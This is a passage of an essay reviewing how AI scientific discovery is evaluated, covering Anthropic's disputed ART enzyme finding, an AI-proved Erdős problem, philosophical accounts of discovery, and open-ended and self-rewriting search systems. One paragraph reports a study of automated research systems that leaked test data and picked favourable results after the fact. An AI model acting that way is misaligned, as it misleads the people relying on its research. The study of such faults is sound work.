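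Sternlicht and colleagues compared stronger and weaker idea generators and found that changing only the judge's prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It also moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points. If a paper claims that one system has better ideas than another because of a smaller gain measured with one prompt, the gain could easily come from the prompt.

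Evaluators can also grade how an AI system did its research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for four faults in automated research systems, including leaked test data and choosing favourable results after the fact. These faults were far easier to detect from logs and code than from the finished paper. Zhang's 2026 test in invented physics scores each stage of research separately. Both approaches can show that a system worked soundly, but that doesn't necessarily make its work original.

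### A CRISPR-like pattern in the DNA of viruses

A dispute in September 2026 centered on these gaps in the record. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene of unknown function and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The resemblance to CRISPR drew attention because biologists first noticed CRISPR, now used for gene editing, as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

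Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around a reverse transcriptase. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions. One agent planned and did each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

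An agent found ART during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern, and looked for earlier papers about it. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the lab that the phage's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They hadn't shown that the enzyme was active, and they didn't know what the system does for the phage. 张 adds that they had no grounds yet for saying it could edit genes.

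Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the work for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Other biologists were annoyed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published anything about the enzymes. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story that The Irish Times republished, reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

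Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects both sides' statements. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing ART, though it acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways.

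### What the two sides disagree about

Everyone agrees that the repeats exist, but there is disagreement about how Anthropic found them. Examining the DNA can't settle this, because it would look the same whoever was right.

One disagreement is over what Claude had already seen. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), offers two kinds of evidence. The session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA, and researchers traced its recognition of the repeats to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is much better evidence than asking Claude to explain itself, and it makes it likely that Claude spotted the repeats in the sequence. It doesn't quite answer Mestre, because a model that had learned from the Copenhagen drafts that these enzymes sit next to repeats might look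 there first, but would still have to read the DNA and recognise the pattern.

Anthropic could address this by checking the training data for passages from the Copenhagen team's drafts. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team began sharing its work. If that model also found ART, the worry would largely disappear, but a failure would be ambiguous because an older model might be worse at biology.

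The second disagreement is about who directed the search. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's own descriptions vary. Its announcement says that the scientists' part "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", but Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, and afterwards the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

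These statements are compatible if "discovery" means noticing the repeats, since that happened in the first phase. But people had chosen the enzyme family, the database and the way the agents worked together. Yoon and colleagues picked reverse transcriptases knowing that this family had already given biology several useful tools, which was a valuable hint about where to look. The brief didn't tell the agents to look for repeats, though. The agents' move from scored lists of partner genes to the raw DNA beside one odd enzyme looks like the rescoping that Zeng considers the mark of a creative machine.

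The two sides also disagree about who recognised that the finding mattered, and whether it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about a biologist's widely shared post. The post argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers already knew about such systems. If so, they may have seen the repeats and not thought them worth a paper.

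The agent judged ART worth reporting, but it was one of 19 reports, and people then had to decide what to pursue. An evaluator would want to know how highly the agents had ranked it. They deserve some credit for recognising ART's importance if they put it first and explained why, but most of that credit goes to the people who read the reports if the agents presented all 19 as equally important.

Boden's distinction between P-creative and H-creative ideas helps here. If Mestre is right about the dates and Anthropic is right about the training data, Claude came up with ART independently, but the Copenhagen team had the idea first. ART would then be P-creative, because it was new to Claude, but not H-creative, because it was not new to the world. Scientific priority usually goes to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic could still have priority for an idea that was not H-creative.

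### An Erdős problem with a checked proof

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come from fields where people can check results quickly. Its example is the long list of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which AI agents are solving several a month.

In January 2026, Problem 728 became one of the first to be solved by an AI working largely on its own. The problem is to determine how large the gap *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved that the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, for infinitely many *n*.

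The proof first sets *n* = 2*m*, *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* + *k*. After cancelling, the question becomes whether the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). For example, if *m* is 5 and *k* is 2, then 21 must divide 252, which it does, 12 times. The proof considers one prime at a time. Ernst Kummer showed in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of carries when adding *m* to itself in base *p*. In binary, 5 is 101, and adding 101 to 101 produces two carries, so 2 divides 252 exactly twice. A counting argument then shows that some values of *m* produce enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

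Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step, so we know it is correct, but that doesn't mean its ideas were new. Nat Sothanaphan, who translated the proof into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), says the overall strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance on the divisors of the same binomial coefficients. Terence Tao called the solution a milestone and wrote that an AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. As far as he knew, nobody had published the result before, but people had found similar results with similar methods. So the theorem seems to be new and most of the approach familiar, as in many good papers by people.

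Tao's description also raises the question of who directed the work. The system received some feedback after an initial attempt, and because Erdős's original wording was unclear, users of the website that collects his problems had to work out what he meant. In this case people decided which version of the question was worth answering, which is part of research.

The correctness of a proof does little to show that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found them in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. The proof checker Lean would have accepted those proofs just as it would accept new ones.

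Still, Problem 728 was easier for mathematicians to judge than ART is for biologists, because a proof contains its main ideas, while phage DNA doesn't show how anyone came to notice it. Sothanaphan could compare the steps of the proof with what Erdős and Pomerance had done.

### Discovery without special capacities

Some philosophers would deny that either system discovered anything. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call their opponents Cognitivists, because they require a discoverer to have certain mental capacities. Three come up most often:

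- **Competence:** the finding expresses skill in the field, or the finder can explain why it matters.
- **Meta-reflection:** the finder has insight into their own strengths and limits.
- **Domain knowledge:** the finder understands the field broadly enough to carry ideas from one problem to another.

The Cognitivist view fits many familiar cases. In 2004 palaeontologists found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil with features of both fish and land animals, after years of searching in rocks where they expected something like it. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. Most people would say that the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers didn't. Cognitivists think that AI systems, like the farmers, don't make scientific discoveries.

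Duede and Friedman's main counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed regular marks on the chart from a new radio telescope. She called them "scruff" and couldn't say what they meant, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. He and others worked out that the signal came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. Duede and Friedman argue that she lacked the deep expertise the Cognitivist requires, yet it would be absurd to say that she didn't discover pulsars.

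Their other main case is a program that looked for better ways to pack items into bins when the items arrive one at a time. The usual "best-fit" rule puts each item where it leaves the least space. Suppose one bin has 4 units free and another has 7, and an item of size 3 arrives. Best-fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 1, which may never be filled. In the program, a language model wrote new scoring rules, an evaluator tested them, and a database kept the good ones. After about a million rounds, the program had found a rule that packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Mathematicians had expected that better rules existed but hadn't found this one.

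Duede and Friedman conclude from such cases that discovery means successfully dealing with a gap in knowledge. A discoverer can reveal a gap, as Bell Burnell did, or bridge one that people already knew about, as the packing program did. A calculator does neither, because it only speeds up work that people could already do in principle. An AI can count as a discoverer on this account without being a scientist or a candidate for a prize.

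Duede and Friedman also consider the objection that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community. Ignaz Semmelweis discovered that handwashing reduced deaths from childbed fever, and his colleagues ostracised him. They think someone with no standing could have made the same discovery and met the same disbelief, which seems right.

The Bell Burnell case is less decisive than Duede and Friedman suggest. A Cognitivist can reply that it took competence to tell the scruff apart from everything else on the chart and to know to follow it up. The farmers' find is also a problem for them, because the fragments exposed a gap in what archaeologists knew. They exclude the farmers because the find was an accident and credit Bell Burnell for how she responded to what she saw, so they are still judging process. They have replaced a demanding requirement about mental capacities with a lighter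 one about behaviour, which has the advantage that an evaluator can check it against a log.

By this standard, the agent that found ART did much what Bell Burnell did. It noticed something irregular, investigated it and passed it to people who could test its significance. If the real discovery is working out ART's function, it is hard to explain why she gets credit for pulsars. One difference is that astronomers soon understood what she had found, while nobody yet knows whether ART matters. Another is that the Copenhagen team may have already revealed this gap, at least to itself. The Erdős proof is a simpler case, because the problem was already public and the proof bridges it.

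### The two cases in FACE and IDEA

FACE lists what a program created and puts a bar over anything that someone else supplied. For ART, the new family is the concept, the particular phage systems are the expressions, and the agent's report is the framing. Anthropic's brief set the standard for what to look for, so the tuple is ⟨Fᵍ, Āᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. For Problem 728, the proof is the concept, and running it in Lean gives the expression. Erdős supplied the standard by posing the problem. If the framing is Sothanaphan's write-up, the tuple is ⟨F̄ᵍ, Āᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩.

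The bars are useful here because they make an evaluator specify who contributed what. If Claude had learned about the repeats from the Copenhagen drafts, the C in the first tuple would need a bar. In FACE's terms, much of the dispute is therefore about whether that C needs a bar, which FACE itself can't settle.

The tuples are much less informative. An agent that writes a routine to sort delivery addresses by speed also gets ⟨Fᵍ, Āᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩, so the tuple doesn't distinguish it from an agent that finds an unexplained system in a virus. FACE describes programs that make things and has no entry for noticing something, but the virus agent's most interesting act was to notice a pattern that was already there.

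IDEA does better, because it compares a result with what the program received and with everything already known. Judging ART on its own, and assuming that it closely matches the Copenhagen finding, the stage depends on two facts:

| The Copenhagen finding | Stage |
|---|---|
| Reached Claude in its training data | Fine-tuned |
| Counts as existing knowledge, but never reached Claude | Re-invention |
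| Doesn't count as existing knowledge, because the team hadn't published it | Discovery |

The last row also assumes that nothing else already known is too similar. If the Stanford system is close enough to ART, the result counts as re-invention or lower, regardless of what happened in Copenhagen. IDEA's definition of existing knowledge presumably includes unpublished notebooks, which no evaluator can search. Bloom's list of open problems has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

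Distance is hard to measure for Problem 728 because IDEA doesn't specify how much weight results and methods should each have. Suppose the theorem is 0.5 away from the nearest known result and its method only 0.1 away, and anything closer than 0.2 is too similar to count as new. With equal weights, the distance is 0.3, and the proof is a discovery. If the method gets four-fifths of the weight, the distance is 0.18, and the same proof is a re-invention. Mathematicians who agreed on every fact about the proof could therefore still put it at different stages if they chose different weights.

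On IDEA's audience measures, ART would score very high for "opinion forming", because biologists disagree about it and have put real effort into arguing about it. But a dispute over credit raises that score as much as a dispute over biology. Problem 728 might score lower, because few people will work through the carries, and those who do will probably agree.

Neither scheme tests whether a result is true. An evaluator could treat Lean as an aesthetic measure that gives 1 to a valid proof and 0 to any other, but then validity would be one preference among several, and a beautiful false proof could outrank a dull correct one. An evaluator would do better to require correctness first and apply the schemes only to results that pass. The Erdős proof already passes, as do ART's repeats and their RNAs, but any claim about what the ART system does needs more experiments.

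## Do they work for open-ended discovery?

The Erdős proof and the ART repeats are finished results that people can examine one at a time. Other systems keep producing results for as long as someone runs them. One good result from such a system is weak evidence that the next will be good, because it may be the best the system can produce. What counts as valuable may also change during a run. Someone breeding pictures on a computer might start by looking for symmetrical patterns and end up looking for faces, and a symmetry score chosen at the start would then miss the best pictures.

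Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, ask whether researchers would call a system creative if it soon ran out of new and valuable things to make. They probably would, since Emily Brontë is considered creative even though she published only one novel. But a laboratory that wants a steady supply of discoveries also needs what researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds to study evolution, call open-endedness. Soros and colleagues list several rival definitions of the term. One requires a system to keep evolving new forms, and another requires that its complexity could increase indefinitely, but neither requires that what the system produces be valuable.

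### Surprising, but easier to predict with practice

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system's output. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

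- **Novelty:** whatever the observer has seen so far, and whichever future item they consider, a later one is harder to predict. For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, some *T*′ > *T* has ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** seeing more items makes any given future item easier to predict. If *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Their informal example is a student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

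| | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 | Error on paper 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 5 papers | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| After reading 10 papers | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After reading 15 papers | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

A television showing random static fails on novelty. No two frames are the same, but frame 40 is no harder to predict than frame 20, so the errors stay flat across each row. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the errors don't get smaller further down each column.

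A game-playing program that has finished training also fails to qualify as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts while it was training. Studying its earlier versions helped people play better against it, yet new versions kept beating them. Once training stops, the program plays every game with the same strategy, so its hundredth game, though it may be brilliant, is on average no harder to predict than its tenth.

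Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a language model trained on a fixed body of text would eventually stop surprising anyone who had fully modelled that text. They allow exceptions when developers retrain the model on new data, or when the prompt supplies new material and something outside the model checks the results. Agents that run experiments and read the results fall under the second exception, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

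Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a later program of the same kind. An average player would find much that was new, but would eventually stop learning from it because the moves had become too strange. Only observers between these extremes would find AlphaZero open-ended for long. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training and then levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

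They reply that the verdict becomes objective once someone has chosen the observer. That is true, but the choice includes deciding what the observer tries to predict, which is the only part of the definition that accounts for value. A system that proved ever stranger and more pointless theorems could pass if the observer cared about strangeness. The novelty condition also covers everything the system will ever produce, so no finite record can confirm it, and an evaluator can only say that the system has been open-ended so far.

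### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built novelty search, which they describe in their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives*. The method ignores how close a candidate is to any goal and favours candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

Suppose a robot must find its way out of a maze, and the exit is just behind a wall. A search that rewards getting closer to the exit will produce robots that press against the wall. Novelty search rewards those robots only until others have reached the same spot. After that, it favours robots that end up somewhere new, including ones that move away from the exit, and one of them may find the way round.

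*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures novelty as the distance from a new solution to the nearest earlier one. If earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 9 metres along a corridor, a new robot that stops at 3 metres scores 1 and one that stops at 6 metres scores 3, wherever the exit is.

Lehman and Stanley got the idea partly from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of variations. Few users had a fixed target, and they could publish a picture for others to breed further. In one published line, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. A search for cars would probably have discarded the frog. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate finds stepping stones, and argue that they often look nothing like what they lead to.

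But difference alone is easy to produce, as the television static shows. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human users. They measured visual variety partly by picking 100 representative pictures and calculating how far from them one must go to reach every other picture in the archive. With the standard settings, the AI users' archive scored 0.614 and an archive bred by random choices scored 0.612, so an evaluator relying on this score alone could hardly tell the two apart. Giving the AI users 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but having more personalities also spread nondescript, noisy pictures through the archive. Earle and colleagues found the human archive more evocative and more diverse.

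### What current systems vary, test and keep

Most systems that search for discoveries today have a goal. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, rewrites and tests programs in much the same loop as the bin-packing program that Duede and Friedman discuss. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct, top-ranked programs go back into the database, and that the ranking method also protects some variety.

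The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent built on a language model. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
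4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and another that always built on the latest agent and kept no archive. Both did worse. This is good evidence that keeping mediocre agents can lead to better ones later.

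| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| **What varies** | Programs that solve a given problem | The agent's own code |
| **What evaluates** | A scoring program, usually written by the user | Programming benchmarks |
| **What it keeps** | Top-ranked correct programs | Every agent that runs and can still edit code |
| **What people fixed** | The problem, the first program and the scoring | The language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents |

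Later systems have put more of the process under the program's control. *EvoX* (2026) lets the search strategy change during a run, but keeps the scoring and the number of evaluations fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the improvements.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents by using a measure based on clades, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A clade is a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and its two offspring solve 45 and 48 per cent, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its offspring 55 and 60. Although A scores higher, B's clade does better overall. The measure captures how much a result helps to produce others, which a test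 of a single product can't do.

None of these changes lets a system replace the standard that people gave it. In FACE's notation, the bar stays over the A. A programming benchmark also has a maximum score, and once agents approach it, their scores barely distinguish a better agent from a slightly worse one. People also do a lot of work on the standard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Zeng would call much of this human work rescoping.

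Luck makes these systems hard to compare. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) notes that researchers usually run each method between one and three times, for a fixed number of rounds. With 300 attempts, they could make one run of 300 rounds, or make three runs of 100 and keep the best result. Which method wins might depend on that choice, so a single comparison can't show which is better at discovery.

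### One skull, two networks

Records of a search show what a system has already explored. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of what a system could explore next by comparing two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. One network had evolved on Picbreeder. The other had the same arrangement of neurons but started with random connection strengths, called weights. The researchers trained it on the finished skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The two skulls look identical.

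Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture shows that the networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons handle the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork with no symmetry until its last layer. In effect, it learned the two halves of the face separately.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while in the trained network it only distorted the picture. The published examples show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues also released the full set of examples.

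They trace the difference to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited that symmetry. The other network was trained directly to produce the skull, and nothing in that training required it to learn symmetry first. As with the two dot paintings, different processes led to matching products, but here the process left traces that anyone with the networks can check.

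### Does the process predict what comes next?

Kumar and colleagues infer that the evolved network is better able to create something new. A network that stores symmetry once can draw other faces by changing a few weights, but one that stores each half separately has to make matching changes to both halves.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested part of this by retraining networks. In their simplest case, they built a network by hand that computes the V-shaped function |*x*| as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), so that one weight can change the slope on both sides. They then trained it on the right half alone, taking the slope from 1 down to 0.25 and back 20 times. The left half stayed much closer to its original shape than in networks that had learned |*x*| from examples. This worked well only when the slope changed in small steps.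 When the new target was a sawtooth, the hand-built network lost its advantage.

The Picbreeder networks behaved similarly. Lehman and Stanley trained them and ordinary networks to change one region of a picture, for example to open and close the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest. The Picbreeder networks did less damage on all four changes that suited their structure. Every network did badly when the new target had an X painted over one side of the skull.

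The four suitable changes came from altering weights in the evolved networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore also tried two edits drawn by an image-editing model, a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network again kept the skull more recognisable over many rounds, though they report that some edits they tried worked less well than others.

These results support the claim that a network's internal structure affects what it can easily do next. They give less support to the claim that the route to that structure matters, because other routes can lead to a similar one. Lehman and Stanley trained ordinary networks to copy how the evolved ones grouped pixels, which reduced the damage on three of the four suitable changes. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network without an evolved one to copy. They trained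 a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced much more regular structure on a Picbreeder butterfly, which suggests that open-ended search may not be necessary.

The shape of the network also matters. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of the orderly structure returned. They also found that orderly structure was most common at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture. Part of the apparent effect of history may therefore come from the wiring, although evolution produced that wiring.

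Human taste is another possible explanation. Picbreeder's users chose every parent, and they may have preferred pictures whose offspring varied in appealing ways. If so, they were selecting for the flexibility the researchers later found. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human users, produced more bloated networks. That makes the algorithm a less likely cause, but because the earlier work both added a goal and removed the users, it doesn't show which change made the difference.

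Drawing a winking skull is also very different from making a scientific discovery. Each network draws one picture, and its variations stay close to that picture, which in Boden's terms is exploration rather than transformation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, as if it had learned addition separately for each. GPT-4 didn't have this problem, but they acknowledge that its correct answers don't show whether it had learned one general method or just covered more cases.

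An evaluator who wants to know what a system can do next should test it directly, by asking for variations or retraining it on a small change, because this gives stronger evidence than knowing how the system reached its last result.

### Adding time to the criteria

Sutton's three steps apply to open-ended systems with little change, since an evaluator can use a log to see what a system generated, tested and kept. The evaluator also needs to check whether later successes built on earlier ones, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allows. FACE's bars still help show who set the standard, but they need dates, because a system might begin with a user's standard and later replace it with its own.

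Ritchie's proportions need more repair. Criterion 14 is the share of all results that are both new and good. Suppose two systems each produce three batches of 100 results:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Criterion 14 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: good new results | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.3 |
| System B: good new results | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.3 |

The overall scores are equal, although A is declining and B is improving. Scoring each batch separately fixes this, as long as the evaluator adds each batch to the inspiring set before scoring the next. Otherwise a system could keep earning credit for repeating its first success. IDEA has a similar problem, because a program that has reached the discovery stage once stays there.

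Requirements about intention fit open-ended discovery less well. Novelty search selects results only for being different, so it would be hard to show that it has the purpose Gaut requires, however much it found. Zeng's requirements describe a repeated cycle of acting, observing and rescoping, but don't measure whether later cycles still produce anything. Zeng treats open-ended and self-modifying systems as "pressure cases", which show great generative power without establishing creativity.

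Even a falling score is hard to interpret, because the easy discoveries in the field may already have been made. An evaluator could start a fresh copy of System A with an empty archive, give it the same task as batch 3, and count only good results that A hadn't already found. If the copy also finds about ten, the field has probably become harder, but if it finds forty, the archive is probably limiting System A.
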